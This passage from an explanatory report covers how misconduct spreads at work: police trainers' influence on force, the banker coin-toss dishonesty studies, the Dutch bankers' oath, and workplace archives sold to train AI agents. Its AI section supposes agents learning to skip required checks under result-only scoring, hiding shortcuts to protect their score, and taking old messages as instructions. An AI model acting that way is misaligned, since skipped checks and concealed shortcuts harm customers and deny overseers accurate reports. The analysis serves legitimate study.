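The outcomes differ too. Officers can use more force without thinking they are doing anything wrong, so a recruit may pick it up as a style of policing. A recruit knows that taking a bribe is wrong, and 21 weeks with three trainers may not be enough to persuade him to do it. None of the police studies measured bribery, theft or perjury separately in enough detail to test this. In studies that measure complaints or disciplinary cases, a code of silence may also hide some of the influence.

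I expect influence to be strongest where a newcomer depends on one experienced colleague and can't easily observe others, as in police field training or on a junior trader's desk.

### Choosing trainers

If the first trainer affects how recruits behave, a department can reduce force by choosing that trainer more carefully. Adger and colleagues estimated that replacing the most forceful tenth of trainers with people like the least forceful tenth would cut force by 5 percent. They argued that this could cost almost nothing compared with a new classroom course, since the department has to pay trainers anyway.

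The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on one recruit. The recruits in the working paper each answered about 2,640 calls after training, of which about three ended in force. The gap in force between trainers at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 338 percent of the average rate, or about two and a half standard deviations. Giving a recruit the trainer at the 10th percentile instead of the 90th would therefore reduce the recruit's use of force by about 29 percent, preventing about one of those three incidents. Reassigning trainers is easy enough to make that worthwhile, but it won't transform a police department.

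Choosing trainers by their complaint histories would be simpler, and some rule of this kind seems sensible after Los Angeles promoted 93 trainers with upheld complaints. But more than 80 percent of the Dallas trainers had at least one complaint of some kind, so a department that required a clean file would have few trainers left. A better measure would compare officers who answered similar calls and adjust for short records, as the researchers did. Even then, a department should read officers' files before rejecting them, because some will have used force only when they had to.

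The department would have to watch for side effects. Officers who want the post might stop reporting minor force once they know it counts against them. They might also leave the use of force to a partner, although counting force against everyone at the scene makes that less useful. A drop in arrests seems a smaller worry. Forceful trainers make more arrests themselves, but in the published data their recruits did not make detectably more overall.

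Finding enough good trainers may be the hardest part. Colby Dolly of the National Policing Institute told Northeastern University that staff shortages had led some departments to actively recruit trainers or lower the requirements for becoming one. Such a department could keep all its trainers but assign recruits to the best ones first. This would cost nothing, and the department would lose little if later trainers also mattered.

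Dallas already assigns recruits almost at random, so it could test such a change properly. For two years it could use a stricter standard for first trainers in randomly chosen divisions and keep the existing standard in the rest. Outsiders could then review camera footage from both groups of recruits to judge whether the force they used was justified, which can't be determined from the existing records.

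## Whether a banker's professional identity leads to dishonesty

Financial advisers who gained coworkers with misconduct records in a merger became more likely to commit misconduct themselves. But disciplinary records can't show whether the coworkers changed anybody's idea of what was acceptable. Three economists at the University of Zurich ran an experiment to look for evidence of such ideas among bank employees. They reminded some employees of their job and asked others about their free time, then gave both groups a chance to cheat for money to see whether the first group cheated more. Reminding people of a role they hold before measuring what they do is called *identity priming*.

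### The 2014 experiment

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large, unnamed international bank for *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). The employees had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. About half were private bankers, asset managers, traders or investment managers, and the rest worked in support units such as human resources.

The employees took a short online survey that began with questions about their wellbeing. The researchers then randomly assigned 61 of them to answer seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them and what they did there. The other 67 answered seven questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched.

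Next, each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew in advance whether heads or tails would win on each toss. Each win was worth about $20, so someone who claimed ten wins could earn about $200. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers said they would pay only people who earned at least as much as a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study. Maurer (2019) explains in *Honesty in Regional Cooperative Banks* that the prizes were gift cards and that a random draw decided who received one.

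The employees also completed word fragments, such as one ending in "oker" that could become "broker" or "smoker". Those who had answered the work questions chose bank-related words 36 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the others, so the questions seem to have made them think about banking.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 133 employees from other industries, such as manufacturing and telecommunications, who answered questions about their work or about leisure. They also tested 222 students, some of whom answered questions about banks, to see whether thinking about banking would make anyone cheat more. The students could win only about $5 per toss.

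### From reported wins to lies

No one could tell whether a particular employee had lied, because an honest person sometimes wins eight tosses out of ten. But honest people win half their tosses on average, so the researchers could estimate how much a whole group lied. Let *w* be the share of tosses that a group reports as wins, and *m* the share of its losing tosses that it falsely reports as wins. If nobody reports a win as a loss, the reported wins are the real ones plus the invented ones:

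*w* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*

Solving for *m* gives:

*m* = (*w* − 0.5)/0.5

The bank employees who answered questions about work reported winning 58.2 percent of their coin tosses. Honest reports would average 50 percent, so they lied about roughly one losing toss in six (0.082/0.5 = 0.164).

| Group | Questions | Reported wins (*w*) | Losing tosses misreported (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank employees | Leisure | 51.6% | 3% |
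| Bank employees | Work | 58.2% | 16% |
| Other employees | Leisure | 59.8% | 20% |
| Other employees | Work | 55.8% | 12% |
| Students | Unrelated to banks | 57.9% | 16% |
| Students | About banks | 56.4% | 13% |

Only the bank employees' results differed significantly between the two sets of questions. If the questions had no effect on them, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

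The formula estimates the share of losing tosses that people lied about, which is lower than the share of people who lied, because many cheats invent only one or two wins. Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26 percent of the bank employees in the work group cheated, or about 16 people, so a few unusually lucky or dishonest employees could have changed the result substantially. The 95 percent confidence interval for the group's reported wins was 53 to 63 percent, which implies that they misreported between 6 and 26 percent of losing tosses.

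### What the inference needs

Cohn and colleagues concluded that bankers were not dishonest as individuals, since those who answered the leisure questions behaved honestly on average. They attributed the extra cheating in the other group to norms tied to the job. They drew on the economic theory of identity, which holds that a person has several identities, such as parent and banker, and follows the norms of whichever one is on their mind. Bankers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the kind of people who go into banking couldn't explain the difference in cheating.

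To get from that gap to a culture of cheating in banking, one has to accept that:

- the work questions increased cheating by making people think of themselves as bankers, and not by bringing something else to mind, such as money
- the leisure questions left people behaving as they normally would
- people who think of themselves as bankers follow their colleagues' norms, and not the public's low expectations of bankers
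- the employees saw claiming a false win as dishonest
- they acquired the norms by working in banking
- other banks have similar norms

Cohn and colleagues found that employees who were asked about their work agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, and people who agreed with this also reported more wins. The work questions did not make employees more eager to be the best at what they do, so competitiveness seems an unlikely explanation. Traders, private bankers and others in the bank's core business cheated more than support staff whichever questions they answered, but the work questions had a similar effect on both groups.

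Cohn and colleagues wrote in their paper that "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry favours dishonest behaviour", but in a summary published by their university they wrote that the study did not show that the industry in general had such a culture. They had also tested 80 employees of other banks, whose results did not differ significantly from those of the main group, but only a random sample of the whole industry could have established whether the result applied across it.

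### Other explanations

In the table above, bank employees who answered the leisure questions misreported 3 percent of their losing tosses, while every other group misreported between 12 and 20 percent. Bankers who were reminded of their jobs cheated about as much as everybody else. In a blog post, *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, Collins suggested that the surprising result was the honesty of the bankers who answered the leisure questions.

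Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, made the related argument that the leisure questions might have caused bankers to cheat less. They thought no question was neutral and recommended several control groups. A group that tossed coins without answering any questions first would have helped. But it is unclear why questions about television would make bankers, but not people in manufacturing, more honest.

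Vranka and Houdek also suggested that bankers might have been living up to a stereotype. Members of the public whom Cohn and colleagues surveyed expected bank employees to report wins 64 percent of the time, about what they expected of prison inmates. A banker who knows this may see little point in being honest if he thinks nobody will believe him. He could have picked up the stereotype from a newspaper, so this explanation doesn't require him to have learned dishonesty from colleagues.

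Cohn and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. They asked 142 other people in banking to predict how many wins bank employees would report, and rewarded accurate predictions. If the work questions had called up a stereotype of cheating bankers, they should have raised the predictions, but they made no difference. Vranka and Houdek noted that people in the leisure condition predicted 57.1 percent wins, while bank employees had reported 51.6 percent. They took this gap as a sign that the original result might be a fluke and called for a replication.

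The work questions might also have made bankers think about money, or feel that they deserved a reward for a stressful job. Cohn and colleagues used the students to rule out the first explanation. But Vranka and Houdek pointed out that the students were playing for a quarter as much money, and questions about somebody else's job may not make a student think of money the way a banker would.

Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, doubted that the bankers' behaviour was necessarily dishonest. According to Maurer's summary, he argued that the rule about beating a pilot participant turned the task into the kind of problem bankers solve for a living, weighing a payoff against the risk of getting nothing. If the pilot participants were all honest, a $100 claim for five wins would have a 62 percent chance of qualifying and be worth about $62 before the prize draw. A $120 claim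 for six wins would have an 83 percent chance and be worth about $99. The sixth win would therefore add about $37, almost twice its $20 face value.

Stöckl was right that the rule made lying more rewarding. But the rule applied to both groups of bankers, so it can explain the gap between them only if the work questions made people treat the survey as a chance to maximize their payoff. An employee who reports false results whenever that maximizes his payoff would be a problem for a bank even if he considered it good professional judgement.

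### The experiment at other banks

Two studies repeated the experiment to check whether the result was a fluke. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, tested 768 employees of two commercial banks, one in the Asia Pacific region and one in the Middle East. Maurer tested 136 employees of four small cooperative banks in central Germany, which take deposits and make loans but do no investment banking.

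| Bank employees | Number | Reported wins, leisure questions | Reported wins, work questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bank, 2014 | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% | +6.6 |
| Asia Pacific commercial bank | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% | +1.0 |
| Middle Eastern commercial bank | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% | +2.0 |
| Four German cooperative banks | 136 | 58.0% | 56.1% | −1.9 |

None of the three new differences was statistically significant. Rahwan and colleagues also tested 242 people from other occupations in the Asia Pacific country, and 272 financial regulators in the Middle East and Europe. The regulators' reports hardly differed between the control questions and the work questions. The Asia Pacific non-bankers reported winning 54.8 percent of the time after the control questions and 58.5 percent after the work questions. That difference was not significant either, but it was larger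 than the one among bankers in the same country.

The new study makes it unlikely that the work questions had a large effect at the two commercial banks, but it can't exclude a small one, so it doesn't disprove the 2014 result. Across both banks, employees reported 1.2 percentage points more wins after the work questions. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95 percent range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 4. The same calculation for the 2014 bankers gives a range from just above zero to about 13 points. A true effect of 2 or 3 points would be compatible with both ranges.

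The new experiments had some weaknesses. In the Middle East, the word test did not show that the questions had made people think about banking. The test may have been flawed, since many employees completed the "oker" fragment as "cooker", a common local word for a stove. In Germany, people tended to skip the open questions about leisure, so Maurer had to exclude more of the leisure group than the work group, and those who remained in the leisure group may have been unusually conscientious. Maurer disclosed that he sat on the supervisory board of one of the four banks.

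Rahwan and colleagues made several changes to the original procedure. Employees could win at most about $140, and they were told the survey was about norms and attitudes among professionals, whereas participants in the original study were told it was about life satisfaction. The researchers tested this new description on American online workers and found no significant difference in reported wins. About 30 percent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of similar research, but the work questions had no significant effect on either those bankers or the others.

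Maurer concluded that his cooperative banks had a different culture from the international bank. That may be so, but his figures don't suggest that their employees were more honest. Those who answered the leisure questions misreported about 16 percent of their losing tosses, about the same share as the 2014 bankers did after thinking about work.

### Which banks agree to take part

Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). According to Sloat's *Do dishonest people become bankers, or does banking make them dishonest?*, a lawyer who helped recruit banks for the study said they worried the survey might expose weaknesses in their culture.

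Cohn and colleagues' main objection, in a reply titled *Selective participation may undermine replication attempts*, was that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to take part, so the new study had tested a different kind of bank. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports that they also disclosed that the original bank did trading and investment banking and had been involved in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices.

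Rahwan and colleagues had raised the problem themselves. In a later article, Rahwan and Fasolo answered that any widely publicized field study would face the same bias, and that researchers could avoid it only by running more experiments before publishing a sensational finding. The advice is sensible, but researchers studying bankers can no longer follow it.

The objection is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. If the result depends on testing a bank with a troubled record, it is weak evidence about the cooperative in Fulda or the average high-street branch. The two new banks may not have had especially good cultures either. Their managers may have been confident, but employees at both cheated detectably after the work questions. A financial regulator could solve part of the problem by choosing banks at random and requiring them to pass the invitation on to employees, who would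 still be free to refuse.

### Later experiments with finance professionals

Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more?*, tested 415 finance professionals and 270 students. Participants saw one true number and one false number and had to report one of them. Telling the truth cost them money. Some read abstract instructions, while others read instructions set in a neutral or financial context.

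The professionals were more honest in the financial context than in the abstract one, the opposite of what one would expect if thinking about finance brought out a norm of cheating. They were also more honest in the neutral context than in the abstract one, so finance may explain little of the difference. The context made no such difference to the students.

In an earlier version of the paper, Huber and Huber reported that concern for reputation played a major role in the professionals' decisions. This could help reconcile their result with the 2014 result. A banker who worries about his reputation may be careful with a financial report but feel free to lie about a coin toss that nobody else saw. The experiments also asked people to think about different things, and a story about finance may not remind a banker of his own employer and colleagues.

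In *Economic Preferences and Personality Traits Among Finance Professionals and the General Population* (2023), Holmén, Holzmeister and colleagues compared finance professionals with a sample of the working population. After adjusting for socioeconomic characteristics, they found only a few differences, including lower trustworthiness and greater competitiveness among the finance professionals. The comparison can't show whether working in finance caused these differences. The professionals may have differed from other people before they were hired, like the Frankfurt students who returned less money in a trust game before they went into finance.

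### What the coin tosses leave out

None of these experiments measured whether anyone learned a norm at work. The bankers in the 2014 experiment had spent more than a decade in the industry, and nobody had tested them before they joined. Even if the work questions brought a norm to mind, the employees could have learned it from a first boss, a business school or a bonus scheme, or held it before they joined. The surveys did not include questions about where they had learned it.

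In the Asia Pacific study, the work questions did increase reported wins among 38 people who had left banking. This might mean that former bankers keep such norms after they leave. But Rahwan and colleagues warned that the group was too small for firm conclusions, and the questions were about these people's current jobs outside banking.

It is also uncertain whether bankers who lie about coin tosses break rules at work. Cohn and colleagues cited earlier research with prisoners in which cheating on such tasks predicted breaking rules outside the laboratory. Government nurses in India who reported improbable dice totals were also somewhat more likely to be fraudulently absent. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the bankers in these experiments. A private coin toss involves no customer who might lose savings, no manager demanding results and no colleague openly spoofing at the next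 desk. A trader who spoofs at work might report his coin tosses honestly because he sees no reason to lie to a researcher.

A bank that tested recruits before they started and assigned them to desks at random could add the work questions to its test. If the questions had no effect at first but increased cheating at some desks a year later, the recruits there would probably have learned something from their colleagues. The bank would need many recruits, because ten coin tosses are weak evidence about any one person.

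### The bankers' oath

Cohn and colleagues suggested that bankers could take a professional oath, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors, supported by ethics training. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether an oath would work. They also recommended reminding employees of ethics when they make important decisions, but some of the research they cited for this is now in doubt. One study found that people reported more honestly if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted it in 2021 because its data appeared to be fabricated. More than 20 laboratories repeated another study, in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating, and did not find the effect.

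The Netherlands was already introducing an oath, which senior executives of financial institutions had to take from 2013 and all bank staff from 2015. Euronext's *Code of Conduct for bankers* says this covered about 90,000 employees. The oath is compulsory for both new and existing bank employees, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Oath or solemn affirmation in the financial sector*. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when balancing them against those of shareholders, employees and society. The NVB, the Dutch banks' trade association, called the oath a significant tool for creating a new culture and said a disciplinary scheme would give it force.

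DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) describes research by Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers, who interviewed about 800 bankers. They found that two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. The finance minister replied that people who broke it would face disciplinary proceedings and could look for another job.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested how bankers responded when a customer mentioned the oath. They sent 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each auditor said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000, had €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it, and were considering a loan. A Dutch budgeting institute recommended that such a customer keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could afford the car without borrowing.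 A loan would have cost the customer fees and interest.

At about a third of the branches, chosen at random, the auditor first mentioned having heard about the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. At others, the auditor first complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than customers, and asked how this bank protected customers' interests. At the rest, the auditor brought up the car right away.

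Without any reminder, 46.3 percent of advisers favoured the loan over using the savings. The share fell to 29.9 percent when the auditor asked about the oath, but a general question about customers' interests did not significantly reduce it. Weitzel and Kirchler took this to mean that the oath reminded advisers of more than the customer's interests.

The fall of 16.4 percentage points is encouraging, but if the visits were divided equally among the three conditions, it is a difference of 11 advisers (31 of 67 compared with 20 of 67). The cause is also uncertain. An adviser who hears a customer mention the oath may remember their promise or suspect that the customer knows how to make a disciplinary complaint. Either would help the customer, but only the first would suggest that the oath had changed advisers' idea of good conduct.

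The experiment tested only a reminder of the oath. Every adviser had already had to take the oath, so there was no unsworn group for comparison. Nearly half of the advisers still pushed an unnecessary loan when nobody mentioned the oath, and that rate might have been higher or the same if they had never taken it. There is also some evidence against ethics training, the other part of the proposal. Weitzel and Kirchler cite a 2018 study by Harms, who also used auditors to test advisers at a Dutch bank and found no effect from its training program.

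Banks could have their loan software display the relevant promise before an adviser makes a recommendation, which would provide some of the benefit without relying on customers. They would need to test this over several months, since advisers might soon learn to click past it. A country that introduces an oath could require it at randomly chosen branches a year before the rest and send auditors to both groups to compare them. The Dutch government started with senior executives and later added other staff, but it did not stagger the oath between branches, so it could not make that comparison.

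## How AI systems are trained on records of real work

People learn an occupation's unofficial rules from colleagues, who also leave behind emails, chat messages and files. AI developers have begun to pay for these records to train *AI agents*, systems that operate software themselves to carry out tasks such as answering a customer's complaint and then updating the account. If the employees who produced the records routinely skipped a check, an agent trained on them might learn to skip it too. None of the reporting on this trade shows that any model has learned a violation this way.

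### The trade in workplace archives

Much of the demand comes from companies that build *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated settings where an AI system attempts tasks and its developer trains it on scores for the results. The Information describes some of these environments as copies of popular programs such as Salesforce or Excel. Others imitate a whole workplace. According to Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack*, the startup AfterQuery sells labs ready-made "worlds" for finance and tax work. Real messages make an imitation office more convincing because they contain misunderstandings and unresolved issues that invented messages tend to lack.

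In April 2026 SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, launched Asset Hub, a marketplace where these companies can sell their code, emails, documents and chat histories. SimpleClosure had already handled nearly 100 such deals over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. The transcription company cielo24 received more for 13 years of Slack messages, emails, files and tickets from the task-tracking program Jira. Its former head put the amount at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes report.

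According to VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026), SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals by October and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. One founder got about $25,000 for his cryptocurrency startup's code and was waiting on roughly $15,000 more for its workplace data.

Brokers also approach companies that are still operating. The data company Micro1 says it will spend $1 billion within a year on internal company records and pays $100,000 to $2 million for those of a mid-sized firm, according to Inc. Russia, which cites Business Insider. Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026) reports that strangers offered a Wired journalist similar sums. One of them claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were paying media companies for old work records. Anthropic told Wired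 that it doesn't buy workflows from active companies like the magazine, and OpenAI did not reply before publication.

Most of these prices come from people with something to sell. Micro1's chief executive estimated that AI labs and other companies now spend $40 billion to $50 billion a year on data, a figure Wired could not verify. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that the research firm Gartner expects spending on AI data to reach only $6.48 billion in 2027. The two estimates may count different things, but they are too far apart for anyone to state the size of the market with confidence.

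Developers have asked individuals for past work too. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the data company Handshake had asked contractors to upload real documents from current and previous jobs, after removing confidential details. Handshake later confirmed it had offered a freelance journalist $1,000 for one article, Infobae reports. Its spokesperson said it licenses professional documents so that labs can test how models handle office work. A model could pick up a bad habit directly from such documents only if it were trained to imitate them, not just tested on them.

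### Spirit Airlines and Meta

The best-documented sale is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the data at a bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million. The sale agreement listed 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, 667,563 IT support tickets and more than a million time cards, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* (2026). Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación* (2026) reports a later count of about 1.9 billion emails.

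The flight attendants' union objected, other airline unions joined it, and more than 120 members of Congress asked for safeguards. Google accepted stricter privacy terms, and the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the judge approved the sale on 17 November. Google has said it will use the data for product development and AI training, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. It is too early to know what a model might learn from the data.

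Meta tried to collect similar data from its own staff. In April 2026 it began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes a memo telling employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees could not at first opt out on company laptops, and that privacy law kept the program out of Europe.

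More than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's program to record their activity for AI training. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. It suspended the program later that month, after the collected data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, 2026). Mathur reported in September that the program was still suspended and that Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data (*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

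### Copying what employees did

*Imitation learning* means training an AI system to reproduce the actions in recorded examples. If employees skipped a check in 30 percent of the records, a system that imitates them accurately will skip it about 30 percent of the time. If a developer makes the system always choose the most common action, it will never skip that check, but it will always skip one that employees skipped in 60 percent of the records.

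An AI system can copy how often employees skip a step without copying their judgement about when to skip it. In an invented example, hospital nurses skip the barcode scan for 30 of every 100 doses, 20 times because the scanner is broken and 10 times to save time. If the records show whether the scanner worked, the system can learn to skip every scan when the scanner is broken and 12.5 percent of scans (10 of 80) when it works. If the records don't show this, the system will skip 30 percent of scans in both cases, which is more than twice the nurses' rate when the scanner works.

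Meta's recordings seem suited to imitation, because the company wanted examples of how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, also wanted agents to learn from employees' corrections. This would help if the agent had made a mistake. But if an employee steps in because the agent is waiting for an approval that everyone else skips, the correction teaches the agent to skip it too.

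### Keeping only the successes

Developers often discard records of failed work so that an agent won't learn to fail. This can make a violation more common in the training data than it was in the workplace. In another invented example, employees skip a check in 300 of 1,000 records. They succeed 90 percent of the time when they skip it and 60 percent when they do it, perhaps because the check takes time and makes them miss more deadlines. Discarding the failures raises the share of records with a skipped check from 30 percent to about 39 percent.

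| | All records | Successful records | Share of successful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check skipped | 300 | 270 | 39% |
| Check done | 700 | 420 | 61% |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 100% |

In general, if a share *s* of records skip the check, and the success rates are *p* with skipping and *r* without it, the share of skipping among the successes is:

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *s*)*r*]

With these numbers, the share is 0.27/0.69, or about 39 percent. If the developer trains a system on the successful records, has it attempt new tasks and again keeps only the successes, the share rises to 49 percent. A third round raises it to 59 percent. These figures assume that the system copies the rate exactly and that the success rates don't change. Attrition has the same effect in a police department when recruits who tolerate misconduct stay and others resign.

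The result depends on how the developer defines success. If the check exists to catch bad payments, an employee who stops one may leave a record of an unfinished task, and the developer would discard an example that shows what the check is for. Suppose instead that the developer follows the payments for a year and counts those that later went wrong as failures, so that the success rate when the check is skipped falls to 50 percent. Records in which the check was skipped would then make up only 26 percent of the successful records, less than they did at the start.

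### Scoring only the result

In a reinforcement learning environment, an agent could learn to skip the check even if no employee had ever skipped it. Suppose it gets one point for each completed task and nothing for a failure. With the success rates above, it averages 0.9 points when it skips the check and 0.6 when it doesn't. Training that raises its score will push it towards skipping every time, rather than 39 percent of the time. Wells Fargo's sales targets put similar pressure on employees.

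Subtracting points for skipped checks can deter an agent from skipping them, but the penalty has to be large if the scoring program often misses them. If the program detects one skipped check in ten, the penalty must be more than three points, the value of three completed tasks. If it detects every one, any penalty above 0.3 points is enough.

This is probably the most relevant risk for the archives that brokers are selling, because buyers often want them as settings for tasks. Nick Heiner, who runs this work at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that prices depend on estimates of how many useful tasks an archive can provide. He looks for archives with varied situations, including disagreements and difficult decisions. The original employees' conduct could still influence an agent working there. If the agent finds old messages in which a manager told everyone to ignore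 the approval form, it may treat them as instructions.

According to VirasoroVirtual, no company has published a comparison of training on real archives with training on the alternatives. Even the benefits buyers are paying for are therefore uncertain.

### What the records leave out

A police trainer who tells a recruit to forget the academy usually says it in the car, so an email archive would not capture it. Some buyers seem to want more of what people say aloud, since one offer to Wired's journalist rose to $2 million if call transcripts were included. But much of what a newcomer hears from colleagues at nearby desks is never recorded on a computer.

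People also deliberately leave misconduct out of written records. If an officer shoves a prisoner and his partner's report doesn't mention it, a system trained on the report gets no example of a shove, only an example of a report that omits one, with nothing to mark it as false. Recordings made by software like Meta's have similar gaps because employees can pause it. Most who did probably wanted to protect medical or banking details, but an employee about to break a rule could have paused it too. A defunct company's old messages may be more candid than recordings that employees know about, because its staff generally didn't expect anyone to train an AI system on what they wrote.

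Reprimands may also be missing. Infobae reports that the terms Spirit's unions won exclude disciplinary files and data from safety programs, and that, according to the travel publication Skift, they also exclude union grievances. The unions had good reason to ask for this, because employees never agreed to give Google their disciplinary histories. But without those files, a mechanic's shortcut that led to a suspension may look the same as one his supervisor let pass. Some evidence of discipline could survive in ordinary emails, unless the company removing personal details removes it too.

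The archive may also lack the reason for an exception. If a manager approved a late refund by phone because the passenger's father had died, the records would show a refund that broke the policy, with no explanation. Even if someone had typed the reason, the removal of personal information could delete it. During the auction, the data company Mercor bid $5.2 million for Spirit's cleaned data but offered $7 million for the raw data, which it would anonymize itself, according to The Next Web. Mercor may have offered more partly because it valued the detail missing from the cleaned version.

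These gaps could make an AI system less prone to misconduct than a human newcomer, because its training data would contain fewer war stories and little of the misconduct that people take care not to write down. But they could also make it less discerning. A new nurse who sees a colleague skip a scan can ask why, while the records would show the system that people broke rules but not when colleagues thought it was justified or what happened to those who went too far.

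Linked records may give a system one advantage over the nurse. Spirit's contract requires the cleaning to preserve the connections between records, so that a support ticket still leads to the emails about it and the change an engineer made afterwards. A system could in principle learn from these connections that a skipped test in March caused a failure in May, which an employee who joined in April might never find out.

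### Which human mechanisms carry over

Of the ways workers learn misconduct, copying routines applies most directly to AI systems. An AI agent can learn a shortcut from thousands of recorded examples, much as newcomers at the aircraft factory learned to use the tap by watching mechanics. But the mechanics used the tap as a last resort, and an agent would learn to do the same only if the records also included the failed attempts that came first.

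If an employee types "the client never reads this part" before leaving out a required disclosure, an agent trained on that record can learn both the omission and the excuse, as a new colleague can. But a language model can reproduce an excuse just because it often appears next to the omission, so the excuse isn't necessarily why the agent left out the disclosure.

The score an AI agent receives in training resembles a field training officer's grades, since both reward whatever the grader values. But a recruit can comply during probation while privately disagreeing, then change his conduct once the trainer has gone. Training changes the agent's behaviour itself, and the agent may have no private disagreement to act on later.

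Gradual escalation matters less when an AI agent is trained on records than when a person learns from colleagues. If employees slid into cheating over a year, an agent trained on records from the end of that year can cheat as they did by then, without going through the earlier steps. Nobody has to wear down its resistance unless earlier training has taught it to refuse.

Fear of ostracism has no obvious counterpart in AI agents, which don't depend on colleagues for protection or company. But an agent could still copy the silence that this fear produces in people if it is trained on records in which employees almost never reported one another. Protecting whistleblowers wouldn't correct this in an agent, but adding examples of good reports to its training data might.

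Shared guilt has no obvious counterpart either. An agent trained on a recruit's false report didn't sign it and has no career to protect. It might hide its own shortcut if admitting it would lower its score, but the cause would be the scoring, not loyalty to anyone.

A bad example could also spread further through AI than among people. In Dallas, a trainer who used twice the average amount of force would have had only a slight effect on the recruits his own recruits later trained. But a developer can sell the same AI agent to thousands of employers, and an agent that had learned a shortcut from one company's archive could bring it to workplaces where no employee had ever tolerated it.

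## Whether AI systems absorb tolerated violations

A shortcut in one company's archive can reach other workplaces only if an AI system learns it and keeps it through the rest of its training. There are good reasons both to expect and to doubt that this will happen.

An AI system trained to imitate records gets no separate signal about which acts broke a rule. Tolerated violations are especially hard for a developer to notice, because colleagues let them pass without writing a complaint. If nurses on a ward scan spare copies of patients' barcodes every day, the records show only correctly scanned doses. A developer who doesn't know about the practice will use those records as examples of good work.

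However, office records would make up a small part of a large model's training text, which also includes the rules themselves, textbooks that explain them and court judgments against people who broke them. Developers then train the model further on examples of good conduct and on written principles. Police recruits learn from a trainer after they finish at the academy, but AI developers can choose what a model learns last.

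### Records of unlawful policing

For well over a decade, police departments have used *predictive policing*, software that forecasts from police records where crime will happen or who will be involved. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used such software around the time courts or government investigators were dealing with corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal policing there. In nine, records from the period of unlawful policing were available to build or run the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

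Records that were available to the software were not necessarily used. Departments and vendors disclosed so little that in most places Richardson and colleagues could infer only a risk that the records had influenced predictions. In New Orleans they thought it extremely likely that some tainted records had gone into the software, but they could not tell how many.

Their strongest case was Chicago, where police had used versions of a "Strategic Subject List" since 2012 to rank people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Most of the inputs came from arrests, which don't require proof of guilt. Federal investigators found that Chicago officers had written false reports, some of which led to false arrests and convictions. Police misconduct could therefore affect a person's score.

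The effect of misconduct on the scores is unclear. In Chicago, 56 percent of Black men under 30 had a score, and officers had disproportionately stopped the same group unlawfully. But the software also counted how often a person had been shot or assaulted, so some of the difference may reflect unequal exposure to violence. More than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70 percent of these people received a high risk score, which bad arrests can't explain. To measure the effect of misconduct, someone would have to remove the suspect arrests and recalculate the scores.

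In 2016, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac came closer to a direct test by running an algorithm published by the company PredPol on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that drug use was roughly equal across races. This showed that skewed records can produce skewed predictions, but PredPol says it leaves drug offences out of its product.

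Predictions can also affect the records that later predictions rely on. A RAND study of an early version of the Chicago list found that people on it were 50 percent more likely than similar people to have a police contact card in the following year. A stop can lead to an arrest, and arrests were among the list's known inputs, although contact cards were not.

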